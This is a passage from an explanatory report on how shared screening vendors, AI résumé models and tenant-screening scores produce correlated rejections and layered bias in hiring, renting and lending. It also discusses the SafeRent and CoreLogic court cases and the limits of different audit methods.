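The cause of the gaps is less clear, because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because the people who later applied differed from those in the tests, which is a risk whenever a component is tested on a general pool.

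Adverse impact could be worse for smaller groups. Bommasani and colleagues also compared eight combinations of race and gender, and found that Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on them. Gender alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women at 17 positions and on men at one.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the researchers expect their counts to be too low. The number of people affected is almost certainly too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't. The applicants also came from many countries, and more than half gave no country, so some of the racial gaps may partly reflect differences between countries.

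### People whom every position rejected

To judge whether repeated rejection was unusually common, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would occur if decisions were independent. Suppose an applicant applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ. The chance of no recommendation is then

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The baseline is the average of this figure over everyone who applied to k positions. It amounts to how often all the applicants would fail if a different, randomly chosen applicant were sent to each position.

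Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, independently of the others, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The study's baseline, which used the actual selection rates, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people and has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points. The excess is much too large to be chance, but people who apply to ten positions through one vendor are unusual. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers about 36,000 people.

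The vendor reused each applicant's game results, so models that gave similar weight to the same traits would inevitably produce similar outputs. There were also only 555 models, so some were used for more than one position. Among employers, 142 pairs shared at least one model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies.

### Is the shared vendor to blame?

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. The companies used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening.

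| Number of applications | Rejected by all, if independent | Rejected by all, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The researchers suggest that the extra agreement at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of screening by one central vendor, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The experiment did not send the same résumé to every company, so Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as one person's if they matched on name, race, gender, age and a few other details. The experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing in other respects, so even employers who all preferred strong applicants would have had little to agree about, and their decisions would have looked independent.

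Real applicants differ in ways that any sensible employer would notice. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have a 10% chance of rejection at each company, while the other half are weak and have a 70% chance. Each company then rejects 40% overall. If the companies decide separately, about 12% of applicants are rejected by all four companies they apply to (half of 0.7⁴, plus a tiny share of the strong applicants). The baseline formula predicts only 2.6% because it ignores this difference between applicants. Companies deciding separately could therefore produce as much repeated rejection as pymetrics did.

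Nobody can tell how much of the excess at pymetrics came from differences in ability, because the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They did not know whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether the models chose good employees. Some people failed everywhere they applied through this vendor, but the data do not show how many of them would have done better with several vendors, or with a vendor that used résumés instead of games.

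### How many applications would be enough?

Any model can score an applicant's stored game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could also test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got usable results for 939. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 models.

Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each applicant to the models that had screened her and any others that had screened some of the same people as those models. This left an average of 145 models per applicant, from which they drew random sets of different sizes. The share of applicants with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only at 25 applications, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

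In a sample of 939, 0.1% is about one person, so the figure of 25 applications depends heavily on the few applicants who were hardest to place. The typical applicant would need far fewer. But the simulation shows that applying more widely helps less than it would if the decisions were independent. And 25 applications through one vendor is a lot, since only 19 people in the real data made 20 or more. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered, so finding a job could take many more applications.

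### Earlier experiments

Before the pymetrics data became available, researchers could only test parts of the argument on public datasets. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether models that share components tend to fail the same people. Its measure is the share of people whom every model got wrong, divided by the share expected if errors were independent. For example, if two models each misjudge 20% of people, independent errors would lead both to misjudge the same 4%. If both actually misjudge the same 10%, the measure is 2.5.

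One set of experiments used 1,000 German credit records and US census data on 3.6 million people. The researchers trained separate models to predict different things about the same people, such as employment and health insurance coverage. In one version, all the models learned from records of the same people, while in the other, each learned from a different random sample. Sharing the training data generally made the models fail the same people more often. Accuracy was almost identical in both versions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. A comparison of racial groups would not have revealed it either, because the overlap in failures was much greater among individuals than among groups.

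Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often than those built on a shared image model, which surprised the researchers. The text classifiers all used the same language model, and they shared more failures when the researchers only added a simple final layer to it than when they retrained the whole model. Shared components can therefore make products fail the same people, but the number of components two vendors share would not reliably predict how often this happens.

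*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on eleven datasets of speech, text and faces, with three competing services for each task. On every dataset, all three services were wrong on the same input more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

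| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive or negative reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improving one service did little to help the people all three had misjudged. Between 2020 and 2022, both competitors also got wrong 27% of the cases a service could have corrected, but only about 10% of the cases it did correct. When Amazon improved its accuracy on the WAIMAI reviews, it corrected 78 cases that all three services had got wrong, but its new errors created another 78 such cases.

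Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists were both wrong about the same image more often than the models were, so using human judgement does not guarantee that errors will vary. But the models' shared failures varied with skin colour. Both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour.

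The systems probably failed together partly because some cases were harder. When both dermatologists had diagnosed a lesion correctly, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent. But difficulty doesn't explain all the shared failures, since the commercial services sometimes all misread facial expressions that human judges agreed on.

These experiments measured wrong predictions, so they could identify mistakes, which the pymetrics study could not do because it measured rejections. However, nobody lost a job or a loan because of the experiments' predictions.

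### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now screen applicants with language models from several companies, but this may not restore variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from five companies on rating how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. People rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand, and a model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one.

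The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, but whether two models came from the same company made little difference on this task. Part of the correlation may come from the human ratings. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, all 20 models would appear too generous, even if their own mistakes were unrelated.

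Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that were filling the same kind of job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview. That is far below the 75% expected if all the firms had used one model, but far above the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if they had picked applicants at random. Kim and colleagues note that some of the applicants who got no interview may have been clearly unsuited to the job.

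As Hedden and Raghavan argue, fewer interviews for some people need not mean fewer people with jobs. Kim and colleagues' second simulation fixed the number of jobs at 30 for 60 applicants, and its results mostly matched Peng and Garg's theory. When all firms used the same model instead of different ones, the people they hired got jobs they liked better, but the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random. The firms did best with the newest models from each company, which made similar mistakes but were accurate enough to compensate.

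Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied how training affects this agreement. They tested ten open models, each in a base version trained to predict text and a post-trained version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model chose between two invented job applicants in 760 comparisons across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age.

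An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Models that chose by tossing a coin would exclude about 1% of applicants, and models that always agreed would exclude half. The base models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%.

Most of the increase seems to come from better matching of applicants to jobs. Measures of how well an applicant's degree, skills and past job titles fitted the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and this likelihood fell in eight of the ten. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

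An audit of one model could find its age bias but not show that the other nine shared it, so Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match. Their exclusion rate does not estimate how many people would get no interviews, because each applicant faced only one rival. The study's design may also explain part of the age result, since an earlier graduation year could make an otherwise identical career look thin for someone of that age.

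Neither study tested real hiring decisions, and the models in both were smaller or older than the best ones available in late 2026. If more accurate models do make more similar mistakes, the mistakes of newer models might overlap even more, but that would need to be tested.

### How much agreement should we expect?

All these measurements depend on an assumption about how much agreement would be normal. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that changing this assumption can make the excess agreement almost disappear. Garg also worked on the résumé study, and the new paper reanalyses a separate multiple-choice experiment from that study.

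On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. But some questions are hard for every model, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. Including d removed most of the excess correlation between models, and some of it became slightly negative.

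This does not prove that the models were independent. The only evidence that a question was hard was that many models got it wrong, which would also happen if the models shared a flaw. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 very similar models that predicted people's incomes. When they analysed these models alone, the method found almost no excess agreement, because it treated every shared mistake as a hard case. The method detected the agreement only when they added other kinds of models. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

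In hiring, an applicant's ability corresponds to a question's difficulty. If 20 models reject an applicant, she may be a weak candidate, or they may all have misread her résumé in the same way. Telling which would take evidence beyond the rejections themselves, such as how well similar people did after an employer hired them despite a low score. Without that evidence, researchers can still count the applicants no model recommended, but they can't show that a shared vendor caused the rejections.

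### Renters and borrowers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for housing or credit. No study has followed a large group of renters like Ana Torres from one landlord to the next and counted how many were refused every time. The German credit experiment compared predictions about old loans, not the decisions of competing lenders. Public data on US mortgages cover millions of applications and can show racial gaps in denials, but they do not identify applicants, so researchers cannot link one person's applications to several lenders.

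The companies that supply the data and scores could probably fill this gap. A screening company that scores the same renter for several landlords could count how often she falls below all their cut-offs, although it might not know whom the landlords accepted. A credit bureau could look for people whose files show enquiries from several lenders but no new loan, though some of these people will have turned down an offer.

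The hiring results are a poor guide to what a study of landlords' decisions would find. A false eviction record could make landlords' decisions match more often than the pymetrics models' outputs did, while differences in the landlords' cut-offs could make them match less often.

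## How landlords, lenders and recruiters act on the combined report

The person who makes the final decision is also part of the pipeline. A leasing agent works from the screening report, the application and whatever the applicant says. The agent can misread a record, trust a bad score or treat similar applicants differently. But the agent may also be the first person in the pipeline to speak to Ana Torres, who could explain that the court dismissed her eviction case.

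Human review could catch errors that every earlier step missed. It could also add bias if staff make exceptions more readily for some applicants than for others. Both effects depend largely on what reviewers can see and what they have the authority to change.

### What each report format lets the user correct

Ana's application could reach the leasing agent in any of four formats.

| What the agent sees | What the agent could notice | What stays hidden |
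|---|---|---|
| "Accept" or "decline" | Little, unless Ana objects | Which record or score led to the result |
| A score of 478 and a cut-off of 500 | That she narrowly missed | What lowered the score |
| "Record found" | That there is something to ask her about | Whether the record is hers and how the case ended |
| The full court record | A wrong birth date, a dismissal or a case listed twice | Her rent payments, if nobody reported them |

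Full records help only if they include the important details. Wonyoung So (2022), in *Which Information Matters?*, examined 25 sample reports from 20 screening companies. Most listed records without assessing them, but one gave only a sum of money for an eviction case, so even a careful agent could not have told from the report whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it.

In TechEquity's survey of California landlords, 37% said they followed the screening company's score or recommendation, while 60% said they reviewed it individually. That review may be limited, since more than a third of the landlords received no underlying records to check. Landlords with one to four units made up 57% of the sample and 62% of those who followed the score or recommendation. This implies that about 40% of small landlords followed it, compared with about 33% of larger ones, but in a sample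 of about 400 the difference could be due to chance.

By contrast, earlier fieldwork by Rosen and colleagues (2021), cited by So, found that large landlords relied more on software and formal rules, while small landlords relied more on "gut checks" and personal relationships. Among landlords with one to five units, only 44% ran algorithmic checks on credit, 59% on evictions and 56% on criminal records. The two findings are compatible if fewer small landlords buy reports but those who do have less time or legal advice to question them. Reosti (2018), also cited by So, found that independent landlords wanted full discretion over their property but also wanted screening services to decide for them, because screening took time and money.

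### Mary Louis's application

The best-documented example of a landlord treating a score as final is *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The account below is based on the plaintiffs' allegations, as summarised in Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The judge had to assume the allegations were true at that stage of the case.

Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman, applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a property run by Metropolitan Management Group. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan rejected her, saying that its screening service had "denied" her tenancy and that her SafeRent Score was below its standard. She offered references from a landlord and an employer. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". Louis ended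 up renting an apartment that cost $200 more a month, in an area with a high crime rate.

SafeRent's customers choose their cut-offs, so Metropolitan could presumably have accepted her. Its policy of refusing appeals seems to have been the obstacle. The other named plaintiff, Monica Douglas, was also a Black woman with a voucher, and a different landlord rejected her after a SafeRent screening. She appealed with help from a housing advocacy group, and that landlord reversed its decision.

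The plaintiffs objected to what SafeRent included in the score and what it left out. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. In October 2021, the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Vouchers are only available to people with low incomes, who tend to have lower credit scores.

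SafeRent allegedly did not consider the voucher, although the housing authority pays its share of the rent directly to the landlord. If Louis's rent were $2,000, the voucher would cover about $1,380, so the landlord would lose only about $620 in a month when she missed her payment.

The complaint had no figures on how often landlords using SafeRent rejected each group. The plaintiffs inferred a disparity in denials from the disparity in credit scores. Kelley held that this was enough for the case to proceed and left for later the question of which inputs caused any disparity. Her reasoning makes sense at that stage, but it doesn't estimate the gap in final decisions, which the landlords' cut-offs and the other inputs could have made wider or narrower than the gap in credit scores.

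### SafeRent's defence that landlords decide

SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. The US Department of Justice filed a statement arguing that the Act covers companies that screen tenants.

In July 2023, Kelley rejected SafeRent's argument. The Act forbids making housing unavailable because of race or national origin, and it does not limit that ban to landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent alone controlled the formula, kept it secret and advertised the product as a way to "automate human judgment". Based on the complaint, Kelley found it plausible that SafeRent effectively controlled whether landlords approved an applicant.

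The judge allowed the housing discrimination claims against both companies to continue but dismissed the consumer-protection claims against SafeRent. She did not decide whether the score was discriminatory, and SafeRent settled before trial.

### What the settlement changed

In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Of this, $1.175 million was for payments to Massachusetts voucher holders who had lost housing because of their scores, payments to Louis and Douglas, and administrative costs. The lawyers could receive up to $1.1 million. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement that November in its *Final Approval Order* (2024).

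SafeRent also agreed to change its reports for five years, so the new rules should last until at least 2029. The rules depend on which version of the score a landlord uses:

- **The "affordable" version.** SafeRent provides the underlying information without a tenant score or a recommendation based on one.
- **The "market" and "no-credit" versions.** The landlord must certify that the applicant is not using a voucher. Otherwise, SafeRent again leaves out the score and recommendation.

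SafeRent may use a new tenant score in these cases only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organisation that both sides accept, has found it valid for voucher holders. It may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company if it names the source.

That exception could limit the settlement's effect. A landlord who required a credit score of 650 would exclude more than half of Black consumers but fewer than half of white consumers, going by the 2021 medians. Landlords now have to make more of the judgement themselves, but they can still base it on credit scores, the input the plaintiffs objected to most.

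### When staff cannot see the record

*CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a later ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned the same company under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, and a different product, CrimSAFE. According to the ruling, which followed a full trial, CrimSAFE searches for criminal records that meet criteria the landlord has chosen.

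In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had a serious brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after CrimSAFE returned the result "Record(s) Found". The report included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant, but the on-site agent could not see them. CrimSAFE gave new users full access by default, but WinnResidential had turned this off for on-site staff because it worried that leasing commissions would influence their decisions.

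The agent told Arroyo the application had failed. She did not learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which she then got dropped. She filed a discrimination complaint with help from a fair housing group, and WinnResidential later let Mikhail move in, 14 months after she first asked. In its response to the complaint, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal record finding because it trusted CoreLogic's reports.

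WinnResidential had a sensible reason to limit its staff's discretion, but doing so left them unable to catch a mistake. The agent knew the family but could not see the record, and the senior managers with access to it became involved only after Arroyo objected.

The appeals court ruled in February 2026 that CoreLogic had not caused the denial, because WinnResidential had chosen the search criteria, restricted access to the details and made the decision. That ruling is compatible with Kelley's, since the SafeRent plaintiffs described a secret formula that landlords could not change. The appeals court also agreed that the Fair Housing Act can apply to companies that are not landlords.

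### An experiment with three report formats

An experiment by So tested how the format of a report affects decisions. The 209 participants were self-described landlords on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each assessed 25 invented, unnamed applicants with similar credit scores. Five had no eviction or criminal record, and the other 20 had records of differing seriousness.

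Some landlords saw only that a record existed. Others saw a rating of low, medium or high risk and could click a link for the details. The rest saw the details without a rating. The paper's regression results imply these acceptance rates, which include applicants accepted with a security deposit:

| Applicant's record | Existence of record only | Risk rating, details behind a link | Full details, no rating |
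|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction case dismissed, settled or unresolved | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| Eviction order or money judgment | 73% | 42% | 68% |
| Misdemeanor, or criminal case without a conviction | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Felony conviction or sex offender registration | 75% | 38% | 55% |

Full details did not help applicants like Ana. Landlords accepted 74% of people whose eviction cases had been dismissed, settled or left unresolved, whether or not they could see how the case stood. They were only slightly less likely to accept someone with an eviction order. From this, So concludes that landlords tend to treat an eviction filing as if it were an eviction. In written comments, about half of the landlords said they applied one rule to all eviction records, while 60% said they considered the details of criminal records. A clear dismissal might still help more than the average suggests, because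 So grouped dismissals with settled and unresolved cases.

Acceptance rates were lowest when landlords saw a risk rating, although the drop for the eviction cases in the first row could be due to chance. Ratings also affected deposits. Among applicants accepted with a deposit, the average deposit rose from about 1.25 months' rent for low-risk applicants to 1.75 for high-risk ones. It hardly changed, from 1.39 to 1.49, when landlords saw only that a record existed.

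So interprets the results as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when better information is available. The evidence for this is mixed. The ratings did reflect how serious the records were, so following them was not necessarily a mistake. Landlords who saw ratings also distinguished more sharply between an eviction order and a lesser eviction record. The gap was 23 percentage points for them and 7 for landlords who saw full details. Because the ratings came with details hidden behind a link, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the extra click.

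The experiment included no false records or incorrect ratings, so it did not test whether landlords would catch them. The participants also had no rent at stake, and 87% managed ten units or fewer. Because the reports had no names, the experiment did not measure how landlords' own racial prejudice would affect their decisions.

### Recruiters who follow a biased recommendation

Recruiters can pass on an AI system's bias even when they show none on their own. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which people chose between job candidates, with or without AI recommendations. Without AI, they selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from an AI that favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

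Testing the human reviewers on their own would have found no racial gap, and an employer might have concluded that the reviewers would correct a biased model. The 90% is the highest rate, not the average, but it suggests that reviewers deferred to the AI a great deal. If a reviewer chooses between two equally good candidates, one from each group, and the AI always recommends the one from group A, a reviewer who follows the AI 80% of the time and otherwise picks each candidate equally often will choose A in 90% of cases (80% plus half of the remaining 20%).

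Following the AI's recommendations can also reduce bias, if the recruiter is prejudiced and the recommendations are fair. But a recruiter who usually follows the AI offers little protection when it is biased.

Recruiters also have little chance to correct a model's mistaken rejections if they read only the applications it recommends, as those using pymetrics probably did for the most part. Their review can then only remove poor candidates whom the model recommended.

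### Who benefits from exceptions

Loan officers may be able to approve an applicant who scores below the cut-off or refuse one who scores above it. Blattner and Nelson's lender model suggests that looking beyond the score helps. But the extra information could include documents such as pay slips, so the result does not show that loan officers' personal judgement helps.

Suppose a lender uses a score to approve 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B, and loan officers then overturn some of the denials.

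| Denials overturned | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| 10% in both groups | 640 | 550 | 0.86 |
| 20% in group A, 5% in group B | 680 | 525 | 0.77 |

Equal treatment narrows the gap because group B has more denials to overturn. In the last row, review helps some people in both groups but pushes the impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold. Even impartial loan officers could produce this result if they granted half of the appeals from each group, but 40% of rejected applicants in group A appealed and only 10% in group B did.

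Loan officers can also widen the gap by refusing people the score approved. If they refused 5% of those approved in group A and 15% in group B, 570 people in group A and 425 in group B would still be approved, a ratio of 0.75.

The court cases suggest that access to appeals may matter a good deal. Douglas and Arroyo both had help from housing groups and got their denials reversed. Louis offered references, but her landlord refused to consider an appeal. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and people who sue are not typical applicants.

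The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) recommends that landlords invite applicants to explain eviction filings, criminal records and employment gaps when they apply, because most people lack the time or resources to appeal after a denial. But an explanation can help only if the person reading it is willing and able to act on it, and many landlords in So's experiment treated all eviction records alike.

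A written policy of disregarding dismissed cases would protect Ana better than an agent's discretion. But if the landlord buys only a score, the agent cannot tell how many points the case took off. The screening company would have to recalculate the score without the case, or the landlord would have to let the agent disregard the score.

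## What different audits can and cannot detect

An auditor who suspects that a landlord's decisions favour one group could test the vendor's score, the leasing agent or the whole sequence from application to lease. The results may differ, because each test needs different data and misses different failures.

### Tests that use real applicants

A vendor's component test is usually the easiest to arrange, because one company can supply the data on applicants and their demographic groups, along with its product's output. If the vendor also learns who later paid the rent or did the job well, it can check whether its score is less accurate for one group. But the test will miss wrong records unless someone compares the vendor's files with the original source, such as court records.

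A test at each step needs a log of how many people in each group reached that step and who passed. It can detect filters that overlap differently for two groups, but the log doesn't show why people failed. An applicant who fails the second step because of a false record looks the same in the log as any other applicant rejected there.

An end-to-end comparison needs only each applicant's group and the final decision, so a landlord could run one without help from vendors. It includes the effect of exceptions that staff make, but it can't locate the source of a gap between groups or separate bias from real differences in how reliably people pay. It also leaves out people who never applied. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of a whole system are harder than tests of a model, because results depend on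 the setting and the people who use the output. It recommends that the companies deploying a system do some of this testing, since they are closest to its users.

None of these tests reveals repeated rejection unless someone can follow the same applicant from one decision-maker to the next, as pymetrics could.

### Fictitious applicants

In a correspondence audit, researchers send employers or landlords matched applications from invented people and vary only a detail, such as the name, that suggests a race or gender. They assign the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap in the replies. They don't need the employer's or landlord's cooperation.

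Kline, Rose and Walters ran a large experiment of this kind on 108 US companies, and Bommasani and colleagues later reanalysed it. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) reports that the largest racial gap was at automotive companies, which were 6 percentage points more likely to call back applicants with distinctively white names than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names. This is strong evidence that the name itself affected the reply, whether a recruiter or a program responded to it.

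The same design would miss much of what happens in a rental pipeline. Suppose an auditor invents two renters with different names but equal incomes and references. If the auditor only sends enquiries and counts replies, the screening company is never involved. If the applications do reach the screening company, it will find no history for either renter, because no credit bureau has a file on them and no data broker has their past addresses. A landlord who refuses everyone without a credit file will refuse both, and the auditor will record equal treatment.

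The auditor could add invented records to the applications, but would then have to decide what they contain. Giving both renters the same records removes any difference that brokers and bureaus would have created between the groups. Volunteers would have real files, but no two volunteers have files that differ only because of race.

An invented applicant might expose one upstream failure. A program that matches records loosely could attach a real person's conviction to a fictitious Maria Garcia with a similar birth date. The auditor would find this out only if the application reached the background check, which employers often leave until late in the process.

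### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues offer a way to describe what a correspondence audit leaves out. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, although everything else in their files is the same. Systemic discrimination occurs when discrimination in some other decision has already changed the files. If police discriminate, for example, equally law-abiding people can end up with different criminal records, and an employer who applies one rule to everyone will still treat them unequally. Total discrimination is the whole gap between equally qualified people:

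total = average direct + systemic

Suppose tenants in groups A and B are equally reliable, but former landlords filed eviction cases more readily against group B. A new landlord also treats the groups differently.

| | No eviction record | Eviction record |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 90% | 10% |
| Share of group B | 70% | 30% |
| Landlord accepts from group A | 80% | 40% |
| Landlord accepts from group B | 70% | 10% |

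The landlord accepts 76% of group A and 52% of group B, so total discrimination is 24 percentage points. A correspondence audit that used only invented renters with clean records would find a gap of 10 points.

One way to divide up the 24 points is to apply the landlord's rule for group A to group B's records, which would give group B an acceptance rate of 68%. Then 8 points are systemic (76 − 68) and 16 are direct (68 − 52). The calculation also works the other way round, but the split is different. Under the rule for group B, 64% of group A would get in, so 12 points are systemic (64 − 52) and 12 are direct (76 − 64).

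The answers differ because this landlord penalises a record more heavily in group B, so the two kinds of discrimination make each other worse. Bohren and colleagues give both versions of the formula, and a third that averages them. Here, the average is 10 points of systemic discrimination and 14 of direct discrimination.

The result also depends on what "equally qualified" means. In a hypothetical case from the paper, three economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally often for Black and white patients:

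- One gives doctors identical files and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients.
- Another lets nurses write the files from identical interviews and finds a slight gap in favour of white patients.
- The last compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status and finds a large gap in favour of white patients, partly because Black patients know less about their family histories.

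All three are right about the question they asked. A rental auditor can likewise compare people with the same screening report, people who gave the same answers on the application, or people who would pay the rent equally reliably. False matches caused by common surnames would show up only in the last two comparisons, even though the matching company might not have treated anyone differently because of race.

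### Two experiments on systemic discrimination

Bohren and colleagues measured how discrimination in a first job search affects a second one. They sent applications from fictitious people to automotive companies, varying the name and whether the applicant had already held a similar job.

| Applicants called back | White names | Black names | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
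| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

Every applicant in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment had some experience, so their audit could not have found the much larger gap among beginners. That gap also affects later applications, because people who don't get a first job still have no experience to list.

The size of the effect depends on how many jobs people can apply for. The researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers, who estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer. This implies that an application has about a 14% chance of success with a white name and 7% with a Black name. If each application succeeds or fails independently, the shares of people who get a first job are:

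| Openings to apply for | White names | Black names | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 |
| 8 (the median in the study) | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 98% | 2 |

Hardly anyone gains experience when there are very few openings, and nearly everyone does when there are very many. Bohren and colleagues estimate that in the median market, systemic discrimination made up nearly half of total discrimination in the second round, and a standard audit of experienced applicants would have missed the systemic part.

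The estimate of a half is rough. The experiment had about 1,000 applications in all, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance, and the share of callbacks that become offers comes from managers' answers rather than hiring records. The estimate also covers only one earlier decision and leaves out school, housing and policing. These figures come from the October 2024 draft, and Bohren and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

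In their other experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for fictitious candidates with identical résumés, and it described men and women differently. The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate three kinds of application: a man's name with a letter written for a man, a woman's name with a letter written for a man, and a woman's name with a letter written for a woman.

Managers rated the women with letters written for women below the men, by 29% of a standard deviation for the likelihood of hiring and 31% for the wage. When women had the letters written for men, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. An auditor who tested only the managers would therefore have found little or no bias, although the managers were passing on bias from the letters. A model, not real referees, wrote the letters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary recommendations.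 The finding is more relevant to an employer whose software summarises candidates for its recruiters.

### Replacing one component at a time

The letter experiment changed one input and kept everything else fixed. An auditor can do something similar with software by rerunning stored applications through the pipeline with one component replaced. For Ana, the auditor could remove her dismissed eviction case and recalculate her score. Removing the case from one input at a time would show whether the score counts it twice. This method, called a replay here, needs the stored inputs, the version of each model in use at the time, the landlord's settings and permission from several companies.

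It can also find components that are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose a landlord's old broker reports only court-ordered evictions, while a new broker also reports dismissed cases. The old score counts only court-ordered evictions, while a new score counts any eviction entry. In group A, 10% of applicants have a dismissed case, compared with 30% in group B. In both groups, 60% of applicants pass if the score ignores dismissed cases, but anyone with a dismissed case fails if the score counts it.

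| Broker | Score | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| New | Old | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Old | New | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| New | New | 54% | 42% | 0.78 |

Each new product passes when the auditor tests it with the old version of the other product. When used together, the two new products create a gap of 12 percentage points and an impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold.

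How much of the gap an auditor attributes to each component depends on the order in which the components are replaced. If the auditor starts with the old pipeline and replaces the broker first, nothing changes until the new score is added, so the score appears responsible for all 12 points. If the auditor replaces the score first, the broker appears responsible for all 12. Starting with the new pipeline and restoring one old component at a time doesn't show how to divide the gap either, because restoring either component closes it, so each appears responsible for all 12 points.

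The auditor could average over the two orders, which gives each component 6 points. This kind of average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, treats the components evenly but takes a lot of computing in a long pipeline. With two versions of each component, an auditor has to run 16 combinations for four components and 1,024 for ten.

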